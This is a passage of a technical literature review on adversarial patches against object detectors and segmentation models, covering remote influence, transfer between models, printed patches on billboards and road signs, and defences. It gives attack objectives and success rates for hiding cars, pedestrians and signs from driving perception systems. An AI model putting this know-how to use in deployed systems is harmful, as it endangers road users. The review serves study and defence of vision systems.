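Patch size affects how well a patch works when its colours are valid. In a small trial on eight pictures, Pavlitskaya and colleagues could not exceed 50% with patches less than 60 pixels wide, but passed 90% with patches 100 pixels wide. In DPatch, by contrast, a patch 20 pixels wide did almost as well as one 80 pixels wide.

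### Printed patches and distance

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3. The patch made the detector miss objects it did not overlap, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed steady. When the patch was at the side of the scene, it had to be larger to suppress detections far away, and it failed on objects that the detector had found with high confidence. They report this test with pictures and a video but give no success rate.

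Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, repeated the attack in more detail on a single indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. To measure the effect of distance, they digitally inserted the patch at many positions and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch lost its effect once its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. If they measured this in the camera's full frame, which is 1,280 pixels wide, the limit was a little under a third of the picture's width. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' bell curve.

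The printed patch was weaker than the digital one in the same position. Both still worked when turned up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. Strong light that overexposed the camera restored the detector's normal accuracy. Coloured light affected the two versions differently, and in one comparison mAP was 0.40 in the real room and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation.

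Pavlitskaya and colleagues' first printed patches failed to hide objects from the detector. They then trained patches with random changes in colour, size and rotation, and report a success rate of 56.1%, but it is unclear whether they measured this on camera footage or on altered MS-COCO pictures.

A patch close to an object has a better chance of fooling the detector. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) placed three long strips around a car and optimised them to lower YOLOv3's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object. The strips lowered that score by 85.5% in digital images, but among printed patches, a sheet on the car's roof worked better than strips on the ground.

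### Outside influence as the cause

These tests show that a patch can hide objects it does not cover, but they do not isolate the reason. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed a test that does. They worked with YOLOv2 and PASCAL VOC, and made one patch for each of the 20 classes. For "aeroplane", for example, they did the following:

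1. Keep only the photographs in which no aeroplane overlaps the top left corner, and set half of them aside for testing.
2. Paste a patch of 100 by 100 pixels into that corner, where it covers less than 6% of the picture.
3. At every grid cell responsible for a real aeroplane, change the patch so that the cell's probability for "aeroplane" falls.
4. Keep all colours valid and repeat over the training photographs.
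5. Measure the average precision for "aeroplane" on the other half, ignoring false detections that overlap the patch.

The last step matters because an attacker can lower mAP either by causing false detections on the patch or by disrupting detection elsewhere in the image. If YOLOv2 confidently detects a nonexistent aeroplane on every patch, precision falls even though the detector still finds all the real ones. Saha and colleagues ignored these false detections, so they counted only damage to the rest of the image.

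Average precision across the 20 classes fell from 76.9 to 56.2. A similar attack with a separate patch for each photograph lowered it from 76.0 to 55.4. On the same photographs, precision was 76.3 with a white square, 76.2 with random noise and 75.9 with an out-of-place object. The loss therefore came from the optimised pattern, not from simply having something in the corner.

The effect varied widely between classes. Precision fell from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes and from 87.6 to 42.1 for trains, but only from 77.4 to 77.1 for dining tables. Aeroplanes usually appear against sky and trains on tracks, so YOLOv2 may rely heavily on their surroundings. That would explain only part of the difference, since dining tables have typical surroundings too. Patch size mattered as much as it did for Pavlitskaya and colleagues. Across all classes, a patch 75 pixels wide left precision at 72.3, and one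 50 pixels wide left it at 76.5, almost the clean score.

Hiding objects was easier than relabeling them. Saha and colleagues also used a separate patch for each photograph to try to make YOLOv2 assign one chosen class to every object in it. They scored the detector as if the chosen class were the correct label for every object. The score rose from 0 to 18.6, so a remote patch could relabel some objects, but far from all of them.

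In photographs from the KITTI driving dataset, where the corner patch almost never touched a car or a person, average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

Saha and colleagues tested whether pixels outside the object were responsible by shrinking YOLOv2's receptive fields. Like Brendel and Bethge in BagNet, they used filters one cell wide, in this case throughout the last part of the network. The altered detector scored 59.6 both with and without a patch, and no single class changed by more than 1.3 points. The patch had lowered the ordinary network's score by more than 20 points, so this result is strong evidence that the attack works through pixels outside the object.

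### The price of ignoring context

The restricted detector was 17 points less accurate on clean pictures. Lost context doesn't explain all of that drop. The narrower field is the same size for every object, so it may not cover the whole of a large one. Precision fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by less than 6 for cars. A fairer restriction would let each output depend on everything inside its own box and nothing outside.

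Saha and colleagues tried to teach YOLOv2 such a limit. For each detection with class score yᶜ, they measured how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each cell (i, j) of a middle layer, adding up all the features Aᵏ in that cell:

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ | ∂yᶜ / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ |

They divided these values by their total, so that they sum to one, and added a term to the training loss that rewards a high share inside the detected box B:

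loss = − Σ_{(i,j) in B} β̂ᵢⱼ

If 70% of the influence on a banana's score comes from inside its bounding box, this term is −0.7, and training pushes it towards −1. The table compares this penalty with the other approaches. Saha and colleagues optimised new patches against each detector.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Without patch | With patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Restricted receptive field | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
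| Training with out-of-place objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on outside influence, middle layer | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Penalty on outside influence, input pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial training (30 steps per patch) | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

The penalty in the middle layer lowered the score on clean pictures by less than one point and nearly halved the damage from the patch. One likely reason some damage remained is that a gradient describes the response to small changes, while a patch makes large ones. The cells of the middle layer also contain information from beyond the box. Applying the penalty to the input pixels should have dealt with that second problem, but it gave worse results both with and without a patch.

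Within this set, more protection generally came with lower clean accuracy, and the best choice depends on how common patches are. Averaged roughly over all pictures, the restricted detector would beat the ordinary one only if more than about 84% of pictures contained a patch, while the penalised detector would need only about 8%. This kind of average is more suitable for a photo library than for a car, because an attacker chooses which object to hide and a single missed pedestrian can matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

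Saha and colleagues note that R-CNN avoids shared features but is slower and less accurate than later detectors, and they do not test it. *DetectorGuard* (2021) instead uses a classifier with small receptive fields in a separate component that predicts where objects are.

### Transformer detectors

DETR uses attention to let every part of an image influence every other part, so distance gives an object less protection. Lovisotto and colleagues developed an attack on attention in classifiers that also works on detectors. They placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top left corner of 100 MS-COCO photographs, covering less than 0.64% of each. They tried to make DETR classify everything as background, and they excluded from the score any box that lay mostly on the patch. The table gives mAP for four versions of DETR, with the standard loss and with an added term that draws attention to the patch.

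| Version of DETR | Without patch | Standard attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

For the ResNet-101 version, Lovisotto and colleagues got the same result, hiding nearly every object, when they dropped the detection loss and optimised the patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer. Saha and colleagues' 50-by-50-pixel patch covered 1.4% of the picture, over twice the share covered by Lovisotto's, but lowered YOLOv2's precision by only about two points. Both attacks used a separate patch for each photograph and full access to the detector, but the comparison is rough because their datasets and objectives differed. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test printed patches or patches that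 work on many scenes.

Many later detectors use deformable attention, in which each query samples only a few points, often four, that the network chooses. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found that the earlier attention attacks barely affected Deformable DETR, because no single point is available to all queries. They then optimised patches to move the chosen points. In one version, one patch steers the queries towards another, which contains the pattern that disrupts detection.

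Average precision on 40 test photographs fell to 0 with patches covering less than 0.4% of the picture. The limited choice of points had blocked one attack but did not confine patches in general. However, the formulas add the pattern to the picture's own pixels and state no limit on the resulting values, so Lee and Kolter's objection to DPatch may also apply to this result.

Alam and colleagues also attacked a system that combines seven camera views of the same area in one transformer. Patches in only some of the views could disrupt detection for the whole system, including in views where no patch appeared, because queries from one view can draw on features from all the others.

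*Corrupting Attention* (2026) also reports that attacks on the attention in DETR's encoder carry over to DINO, a newer detector with deformable attention, and attributes the weakness to the structure of attention itself. It cites evidence that adversarial examples transfer readily between variants of DETR but much less well to Faster R-CNN. This makes an attack harder when the attacker does not know which kind of detector is in use.

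Transformers are not the most vulnerable detectors in every test. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, attacked three detectors using only their reported boxes and scores. They counted an attack as successful if the confidence for the picture's top class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below. The success rate was 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer, 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 89.7% for Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN rate is hard to reconcile with its listed fall in confidence of only 0.075. The method also favours positions on or near objects, so its success rates are weak evidence of remote influence. Nobody appears to have tested the transformer detectors of 2025 and 2026 as Saha and colleagues tested theirs, with no overlap between patch and objects and no credit for false detections on the patch.

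## Can a patch change the segmentation of areas it does not touch?

A patch can change the labels of distant parts of a scene if it is added digitally and the model uses context from distant parts of the image. In such tests, attackers have removed cars from the output and caused models to label the middle of a road as pavement. Printed patches have so far mainly changed the labels of the areas around them.

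In a segment-then-classify pipeline, cutting out an object protects it from a patch elsewhere in the image only if the patch does not change the object's mask. Semantic segmentation is especially vulnerable because a single pass over the image determines both the boundary and the label of each region.

### An objective with two masks

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) measures remote influence separately from damage under the patch by using two masks that must not overlap (M ⊙ F = 0). M marks the pixels that the attacker may alter, and F marks the pixels whose labels should change. If M covers part of a wall and F covers a parked car, for example, the attacker can change the car's labels only by altering pixels outside the car.

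Let x be the picture, δ the attacker's change to it, and f(·)ⱼ the network's output at pixel j. The network labelled that pixel yⱼ before the attack, and the attacker wants it to have the label tⱼ. With J as the cost of a wrong prediction, the attacker looks for

δ̂ = arg min_δ [ Σ_{Fⱼ=1} J(tⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ) + Σ_{Fⱼ=0} J(yⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ) ]

The first sum is small when the car's pixels take the attacker's label, and the second is small when all other pixels keep their original labels. In the experiments, the other pixels kept their labels more than 98% of the time, so a car could disappear from an output that otherwise looked normal.

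The attacker adds δ to the existing colours and must keep it within a size limit, set either by the largest change at any pixel (L∞) or by the L2 norm. A sticker replaces the colours, so the tests cover digital perturbations of limited size, not printable patches.

### How far the influence reaches

Nakka and Salzmann used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from a car-mounted camera, at 1,024 by 512 pixels. They chose 150 images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the image, and tried to give every vehicle and person the label of the nearest background, such as road or building. The attacker could alter any static part of the scene more than a set distance from these objects.

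The table shows the share of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label under the L∞ limit. The attack stopped once this share reached 90%, so 90% is a ceiling.

| Network | How it gathers context | No gap | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | ordinary convolutions | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | convolutions with spread-out windows | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
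| DANet | attention between all places | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | averages over large blocks and the whole picture | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | learned links between all places | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

Shelhamer and colleagues introduced the FCN design. Here FCN has the same ResNet backbone as PSPNet, PSANet and DANet, so the large differences between the four networks probably come from the layers that gather context.

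How a network uses context seems to predict the damage from such attacks better than its accuracy does, although Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive. DANet's mIoU on clean images was 67, one point above FCN's, yet at 100 pixels the attack relabelled 43% of the targeted pixels on DANet and none on FCN.

The distances are impressive, but the attacker was allowed to change every static pixel beyond the gap (M), which could be much of the picture, and the researchers optimised a new perturbation for each photograph. When they limited the L2 norm instead, success at 100 pixels fell from 60% to 23% on PSPNet, although it stayed at 66% on PSANet.

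In another experiment, the optimisation chose the most effective blocks of background, each 60 by 120 pixels, and kept only 5% of the static area. There was no minimum distance this time. The attack still relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels on PSANet and 21% on both PSPNet and DANet, but only 1% on FCN.

### One pattern for every scene

Nakka and Salzmann also trained an untargeted universal perturbation on 100 Cityscapes images, always placing it in the centre, and tested it on 400 others. When the perturbation covered 2.3% of the image, it changed the labels of 4% of pixels on FCN, 11% on PSPNet and 60% on PSANet.

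These shares include pixels in the altered area. On FCN, that area could account for more than half of the changed labels, and in Nakka and Salzmann's example pictures the damage stays there. The damage spread much further on the other two networks. Enlarging the perturbation to 9% of the picture raised the share to 83% on PSPNet and 90% on PSANet, compared with 18% on FCN.

The universal perturbation changed colour values by up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who could choose any colour might do more damage, if printing preserved the pattern.

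*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* compares one-scene and universal patterns more directly. The researchers placed a two-metre decal on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial pictures and tried to make SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation transformer, stop labelling the vehicles as vehicles. They separately counted the vehicle pixels that lost their label under the decal and outside it. The table shows the results on 24 pictures.

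| Decal | Lost under the decal | Lost away from the decal |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one picture, any colours | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Made for one picture, printable | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Universal, any colours | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Universal, printable | 25.2% | 3.0% |

The objective was the same in every row, so the method could produce strong effects beyond the decal. Most of those effects disappeared when one decal had to work on every vehicle, from every height and in every position. Even on its training pictures, a universal decal removed only 3.3% of the vehicle pixels away from the decal, so poor generalisation to new vehicles does not explain the loss.

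The decal in this test lay on the vehicle, so the areas counted as "away" from it were still part of the same object. A decal beside the vehicle would probably have had even less influence. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust dramatic pictures of remote attacks unless their makers state whether the pattern was made for that one picture.

### Planting an object at a chosen spot

The attacks above try to erase objects or damage the output generally. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) instead tries to make a model predict a chosen class at a chosen place, such as a tree in the middle of the road, using a patch elsewhere in the image.

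Let m be a mask over the chosen place and t the desired output there. The operator A pastes patch P into photograph x at location l and scale s, and S is the segmentation model. The attacker minimises

E_{x,l,s} [ D( m ⊙ S(A(x, P, l, s)), t ) ]

D measures the difference between the two outputs. For busy street scenes, Mirsky used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike Nakka and Salzmann's objective, Mirsky's ignores everything outside the chosen place, so it doesn't penalize the patch for damaging the rest of the output.

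Training a patch on all positions at once often failed, because its influence depends on both the scene and where the patch lies in it. Mirsky therefore started with the patch near one position and gradually widened the area in which it could appear. In a test with 70,000 street images, the patch was meant to make the model label the centre of the image as "tree". The radius of the permitted area grew by one pixel whenever the success rate reached 25%, and the area covered the whole image after an hour. The gradual method then overtook ordinary training by 35%.

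The main tests used CamVid, another collection of street scenes, and models that each paired one of eight encoders (feature extractors) with one of five segmentation designs. An attack succeeded if the model assigned the chosen class to at least 80% of the chosen spot, and Mirsky left out pictures where that class was already there. Across the four classes that worked best, the average success rate reached 93% on the most vulnerable models.

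That maximum is not typical. On one model, patches made for single pictures succeeded 65% of the time for "building" and 50% for "tree". Patches trained on many pictures and positions, then tested on new pictures, succeeded 25% of the time for "building" and 98% for "tree". Mirsky suggests that varied training can produce stronger methods of attack but prevents a patch from relying on details of one scene.

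Several findings suggest that IPatch exploits context. It could not make a segmentation model predict an object away from the patch on a blank image. On real scenes, "road" was easy to produce anywhere below the horizon, but "building" was hard to produce at the top centre, where buildings are rare. The attack also worked better when it could extend an existing region, such as a car or a pavement, than when it had to create an isolated one.

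The blank-image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same method worked on a blank image when Mirsky attacked the detector YOLOv3. It remains unclear why. A blank image is also unlike anything in the models' training data. A stronger test would keep the scene and remove only the model's access to distant context, as Saha and colleagues did for a detector.

Mirsky found it hard to make a patch that planted an object elsewhere in the segmentation map without disturbing the area around the patch. Requiring the rest of the output to stay normal weakened the remote effect. An IPatch is therefore often conspicuous in the segmentation map, even if the object it plants looks plausible.

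### The disagreement about PSPNet

Mirsky ranked PSPNet as the least vulnerable design, whereas Nakka and Salzmann found it highly vulnerable. The two findings are more compatible than they appear, because PSPNet is the only design they share. Nakka and Salzmann compared it with FCN, which has no special layers for distant context. Mirsky compared it with FPN, Linknet and Unet++, which all combine features from several scales. PSPNet could easily be more vulnerable than FCN and less vulnerable than the other three.

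The goals also differed. Nakka and Salzmann's attacker could alter large areas of background and only had to merge objects into whatever lay next to them. Mirsky's attacker had to produce a specific class at a small spot using one patch. For the ranking, Mirsky tried four classes on ten pictures per model and trained each patch for at most three minutes. Many patches were still improving when training stopped, so a low score may partly mean that PSPNet takes longer to attack.

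A third comparison also suggests that PSPNet is vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) pasted patches near the centre of Cityscapes pictures. Their loss ignored the pixels under the patch and concentrated on pixels that the model still labelled correctly. A patch covering 3.8% of the picture, trained for varying positions and sizes, reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 23, compared with 73 for a random pattern of the same size. The drop was smaller for the other three networks, from 61 to 29 for BiSeNet, 67 to 50 for ICNet and 71 to 59 for DDRNet.

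Nobody appears to have run both Mirsky's attack and an untargeted one on the same trained PSPNet. Comparing them would show whether the network resists planted objects in particular.

Scores vary widely between laboratories. Nesti and colleagues report that a 300 by 600 pixel patch, fixed in the centre, reduced BiSeNet's mIoU to 5. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, followed the published settings and report a score of 44.6 for the same attack and patch size. When two runs of one attack differ this much, small differences between networks in separate papers are hard to interpret.

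### Attention as a route

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* tests how far attention spreads a patch's influence in segmentation models, using a 150 by 150 pixel digital patch in a corner of ADE20K images. The attack aims for a complete false map that replaces every class in the scene with one that is absent. The score is the mIoU between the model's output and that false map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

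A model without attention scored 5.9, one with attention limited to local windows scored 29.3, and one with global attention scored 74.6. These models also differed in other ways. Two more models kept the first model's final layers, called UPerNet, but replaced its convolutional backbone with one that uses attention. The one with local attention scored 20.8, and the one with global attention scored 79.2.

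Two further models help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer. PoolFormer, which is laid out like a transformer but uses local pooling instead of attention, scored 9.6. A convolutional network with a global attention layer on top scored 40.4. The vulnerability therefore seems to come mostly from attention, although the researchers did not train otherwise identical models with and without it.

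Distance from the patch gave little protection when the model used global attention. On SegFormer, the attack scored between 46.6 and 49.3 with the patch in the four corners and 52.4 with it in the centre. By contrast, Nakka and Salzmann's attack on FCN lost almost all its effect within 50 pixels.

The researchers then limited how much attention any one part of the image could receive. They squashed the matching scores into a fixed range before the softmax so that no single weight could exceed a threshold T, and found that T = 0.3 worked best. They also dropped half of the weights at random each time the model ran. On SegFormer, the two changes together lowered the attack's score from 49.3 to 33.7, and the cap alone produced nearly all of the drop. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

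A cap on each weight does not cap the influence of a whole patch, however, because a patch usually covers many places and each can have a large weight. If ten places in a grid of 1,024 have the highest permitted score and the others have the lowest, the ten together receive about 81% of the attention, even with T = 0.3.

Outside the patch, the ordinary SegFormer labelled 82.1% of pixels correctly on clean pictures and 7.6% under attack. The protected version labelled 13.9% correctly under attack. The protection made it harder to produce the exact map the attacker wanted, but most pixels outside the patch were still labelled wrongly.

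### Patches made for another model

In all the strongest results so far, the attacker has the model under attack. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested whether patches also work on other models. They trained one patch for each of seven networks and tried every patch on every network. Each patch measured 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, and always lay in the centre.

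In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by training one patch of the same size on two networks, the transformer SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S. They trained it first on SegFormer alone and then on both, with an extra term that rewarded changes on which the two networks' gradients agreed. The table gives mIoU from both studies, with the first three columns of scores taken from Shekhar and colleagues.

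| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful patch from another network | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 77.9 | 86.3 | 73.0 (used in training) |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 79.1 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 62.0 | 65.4 | not tested |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 29.9 | 68.4 | 60.4 |
| SegFormer | 81.2 | 44.9 | 81.0 | not comparable |

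In the 2025 tests, a patch made for one network had almost no effect on the others. Even within the PIDNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, mIoU never fell by more than a quarter of a point. But in 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues made a patch that lowered mIoU by 10% to 17% of its clean value on the four networks they had not trained it on.

OmniPatch harmed PIDNet-L more than the patch that Shekhar and colleagues had optimised on PIDNet-L itself. Better transfer probably doesn't fully explain this, because Aggarwal and colleagues also chose the patch's position for each picture, favouring areas around poles where SegFormer was least certain. They report that this did more damage than central or random placement. An attacker with a printed patch cannot move it to the most sensitive place in every frame. The two BiSeNet networks give the fairest test of transfer, since PIDNet-M and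 PIDNet-L are close relatives of a network used in training.

Neither study offers much evidence that a patch can alter distant areas on a network the attacker has not seen. In Aggarwal and colleagues' example pictures, the damage clusters around the patch on every network shown. Shekhar and colleagues likewise found that patches on convolutional networks mostly affected nearby areas, while on SegFormer the effect spread to distant ones. BiSeNetV2, which the example pictures do not include, may be an exception. It is convolutional, but its score fell by more than half, a drop that is hard to explain by damage near so small a patch.

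Other work, using different measures, found more transfer. Mirsky tested patches made for one model on 36 others. The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 25.3%, while its results section gives a range of 11% to 37%. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports success in 47% to 60% of cases between two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, and in 19% to 39% between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3. These figures are shares of cases in which the attack reached its particular goal, so they cannot be converted into a loss of mIoU.

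Labarbarie and colleagues examined networks' internal features to find out why patches transfer poorly. They optimised a patch to disturb ResNet-50's features as much as possible outside the patch's own area. The patch reduced ResNet-50's classification accuracy from 76.1% to 0.7%, but it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, which they had not used in the optimisation, only from 70.1% to 63.0%. Faint noise optimised for the same purpose reduced ResNet-50's accuracy less than the patch did, but reduced ResNet-18's far more, to 33.2%.

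The patch mainly disturbed a small set of features. Forcing it to disturb the features that the noise disturbed most did not make it transfer better. In a separate test, a patch lost much of its effect as researchers retrained a network for a different task, and within 600 training steps the patch was disturbing different features. Patches of this kind seem to depend on details of one network's weights, which even modest retraining can change.

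### Billboards and posters

Nesti and colleagues tested their patches under increasingly realistic conditions. After the digital tests, they put patches on three billboards, each 3.75 by 7.5 metres, in the driving simulator CARLA and photographed them from a simulated car. They optimised a separate patch for each site using the exact positions of the camera and billboard, which usually worked better than training for random positions.

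The table compares mIoU with a random pattern and with an optimised one. The digital and simulated patches were both 150 by 300 pixels, and the digital ones covered 2.1% of the image.

| Network | Digital | Billboard 1 | Billboard 2 | Billboard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 70 → 58 | 51 → 48 | 64 → 61 | 63 → 59 |
| BiSeNet | 63 → 45 | 44 → 31 | 60 → 58 | 47 → 45 |
| DDRNet | 73 → 65 | 51 → 46 | 62 → 49 | 65 → 59 |
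| PSPNet | 76 → 42 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Most losses on billboards were between two and six points, though two reached 13. ICNet and BiSeNet generally lost less than in the digital test, while DDRNet's average loss was about the same in both. Patches trained without variation in position had been the strongest in the digital test, but on billboards they caused losses at most two points larger than a random pattern did.

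To test a patch outdoors, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 pictures while driving through their city, trained a patch against ICNet on them, and printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. The poster changed the labels of a sizeable area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the scene far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened as the camera moved farther from the poster. The researchers show these results only in pictures and give no score.

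They conclude that segmentation models are fairly robust to patches in the real world. The evidence supports this for the networks they tested, but ICNet had been the most robust of the four in their digital tests, and they left PSPNet out of the realistic tests because it is too slow for driving. The poster was also only a fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards. None of these studies tests a large printed patch against a model with global attention, which would be a harder test.

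Later work has added little physical evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues did not print their patch. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* reports no successful attacks in photographs of printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, but calculates from the number of trials that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. The rate predicted in simulation was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack.

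## What if the patch lies on the object or spoils its mask?

Cut-out classification does not protect an object that has the patch stuck to it, because a correct mask includes the patch and the classifier still receives it. A patch elsewhere in the scene can also cause an error if it makes the segmenter miss the object or draw the wrong outline. Experiments with road signs show that small patches on an object can change its label. There is less evidence that patches can spoil masks. Researchers have badly damaged the masks of Segment Anything models, but nearly always by adding faint noise to the whole image.

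### A patch inside the mask

If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, the photographs with and without the sticker differ inside the sign's mask, so the independence argument no longer applies.

Cutting out the object also raises the patch's share of the classifier's input. Suppose a sign fills 10% of a photograph and a sticker on it fills 2%. If the classifier takes the whole photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, the sticker occupies about 1,000 pixels. If the pipeline instead cuts out the sign and enlarges it to fill the same input, the sticker grows to about 10,000 pixels, or 20% of the input, assuming the sign is square. An octagonal sign would leave the corners blank, so the sticker would fill 17% of the input but still 20% of the sign. Dutta and Zhang's toaster patch covered only 14% of the picture and almost always succeeded.

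The patch's larger share of the cut-out does not by itself reduce the scores it must produce. In the simple model with 49 cells, the sign would cover about five cells of the full picture, and the patch would cover one of those. If the other four each score 10 for "stop sign", the patch's cell must score more than 40 for another class. In the cut-out, the sign covers all 49 cells and the patch covers ten of them. The other 39 cells total 390 for "stop sign", so each patch cell must score more than 39. The two thresholds are almost the same because the crop magnifies the sign and the patch equally.

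The attacker also benefits because the classifier no longer has any evidence from the surroundings and, if the camera recorded the sticker sharply, receives its pattern in more detail. A defence that guarantees the label only against patches covering up to 3% of the input would no longer apply.

### Stickers on road signs

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested classifiers that receive one cropped sign at a time. They used 2,000 pictures from GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 classes of sign, and optimised a separate digital patch for each picture. The patch covered 2.4% of the crop at a random position, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 76.6% on ResNet-50 and from 97.9% to 76.1% on a small convolutional network. If such a crop filled 10%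 of a road scene, the patch would cover 0.24% of the scene.

These were rectangular crops, so some patches may have lain partly beside the sign. The study also has no comparison with a plain square of the same size, so some of the errors may come from the patch covering the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, built a benchmark to measure how well stickers on signs would work under realistic conditions. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, the researchers used its mask to find reference points on its edge, which determine how to stretch a patch to match the viewing angle. They then compared the sign's pixel values with those of a standard picture of the same sign, and used the difference to set a contrast α and a brightness β for the patch P:

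P_relit = αP + β

A patch on a sign in shadow therefore becomes darker and loses contrast. They chose this method by comparing several methods using 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a patch.

This version of the benchmark groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The attacker had full access to the detector, and one patch had to work on every sign in a class. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. The table compares success rates on these realistic pictures with those from a simpler test, which pastes a patched synthetic sign onto a photograph at a random position.

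| Patch size | Detector | Synthetic signs | Realistic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 56.1% |
| | YOLOF | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| | DINO | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

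These patches would cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the face of a 36-inch stop sign. Hingun and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers reported high success in physical tests partly because they used patches close to the largest size.

Lighting accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the measured success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The patch's position also mattered a lot, but matching the exact perspective mattered less. The researchers conclude that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where even the smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39%.

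Training the detectors on patched signs helped considerably. The smallest patch then succeeded on 5.1% of signs with Faster R-CNN, 12.7% with YOLOF and 0.1% with DINO. The largest patch still succeeded on 53.6% with Faster R-CNN and 64.3% with YOLOF, but on only 4.3% with DINO.

REAP tests detectors that process the whole street scene, not classifiers that see only a cut-out object. But its patches lie on the signs, so a strict cut-out would still contain them. Its success rate counts both missed and mislabeled signs, so it does not show how often a detector located a sign correctly but mislabeled it.

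### A cylinder labelled as a cube

In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) attached a printed patch to an object and changed the label a small segmentation network gave it. They had trained the network on 23,400 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In simulation, patches made for single pictures changed 95% of the output pixels as intended.

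For the printed patch, they simulated one arrangement of objects from many angles and distances and under different lighting. They also averaged neighbouring pixels, which made the pattern depend less on very fine detail. The network labelled a real blue cylinder correctly without the patch and as a cube with it. They give one example and call for a more thorough study, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often.

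This network labels each pixel directly. Kontár and Horváth chose it because a design such as Mask R-CNN predicts an object's outline and class in separate branches, so a patch might change the predicted class but leave the mask intact. A cut-out pipeline separates the two steps even further, so a patch on the cylinder could also produce the label "cube" without changing the outline.

They also showed that very small patches can affect large areas. In a Cityscapes street scene, a digital patch of 2 by 2 pixels on a parked car's headlamp changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. An attacker cannot choose all those labels freely. Four pixels with three 8-bit colour values each allow 2⁹⁶ patches, fewer than the 19²³ ways to label 23 pixels with the dataset's 19 classes.

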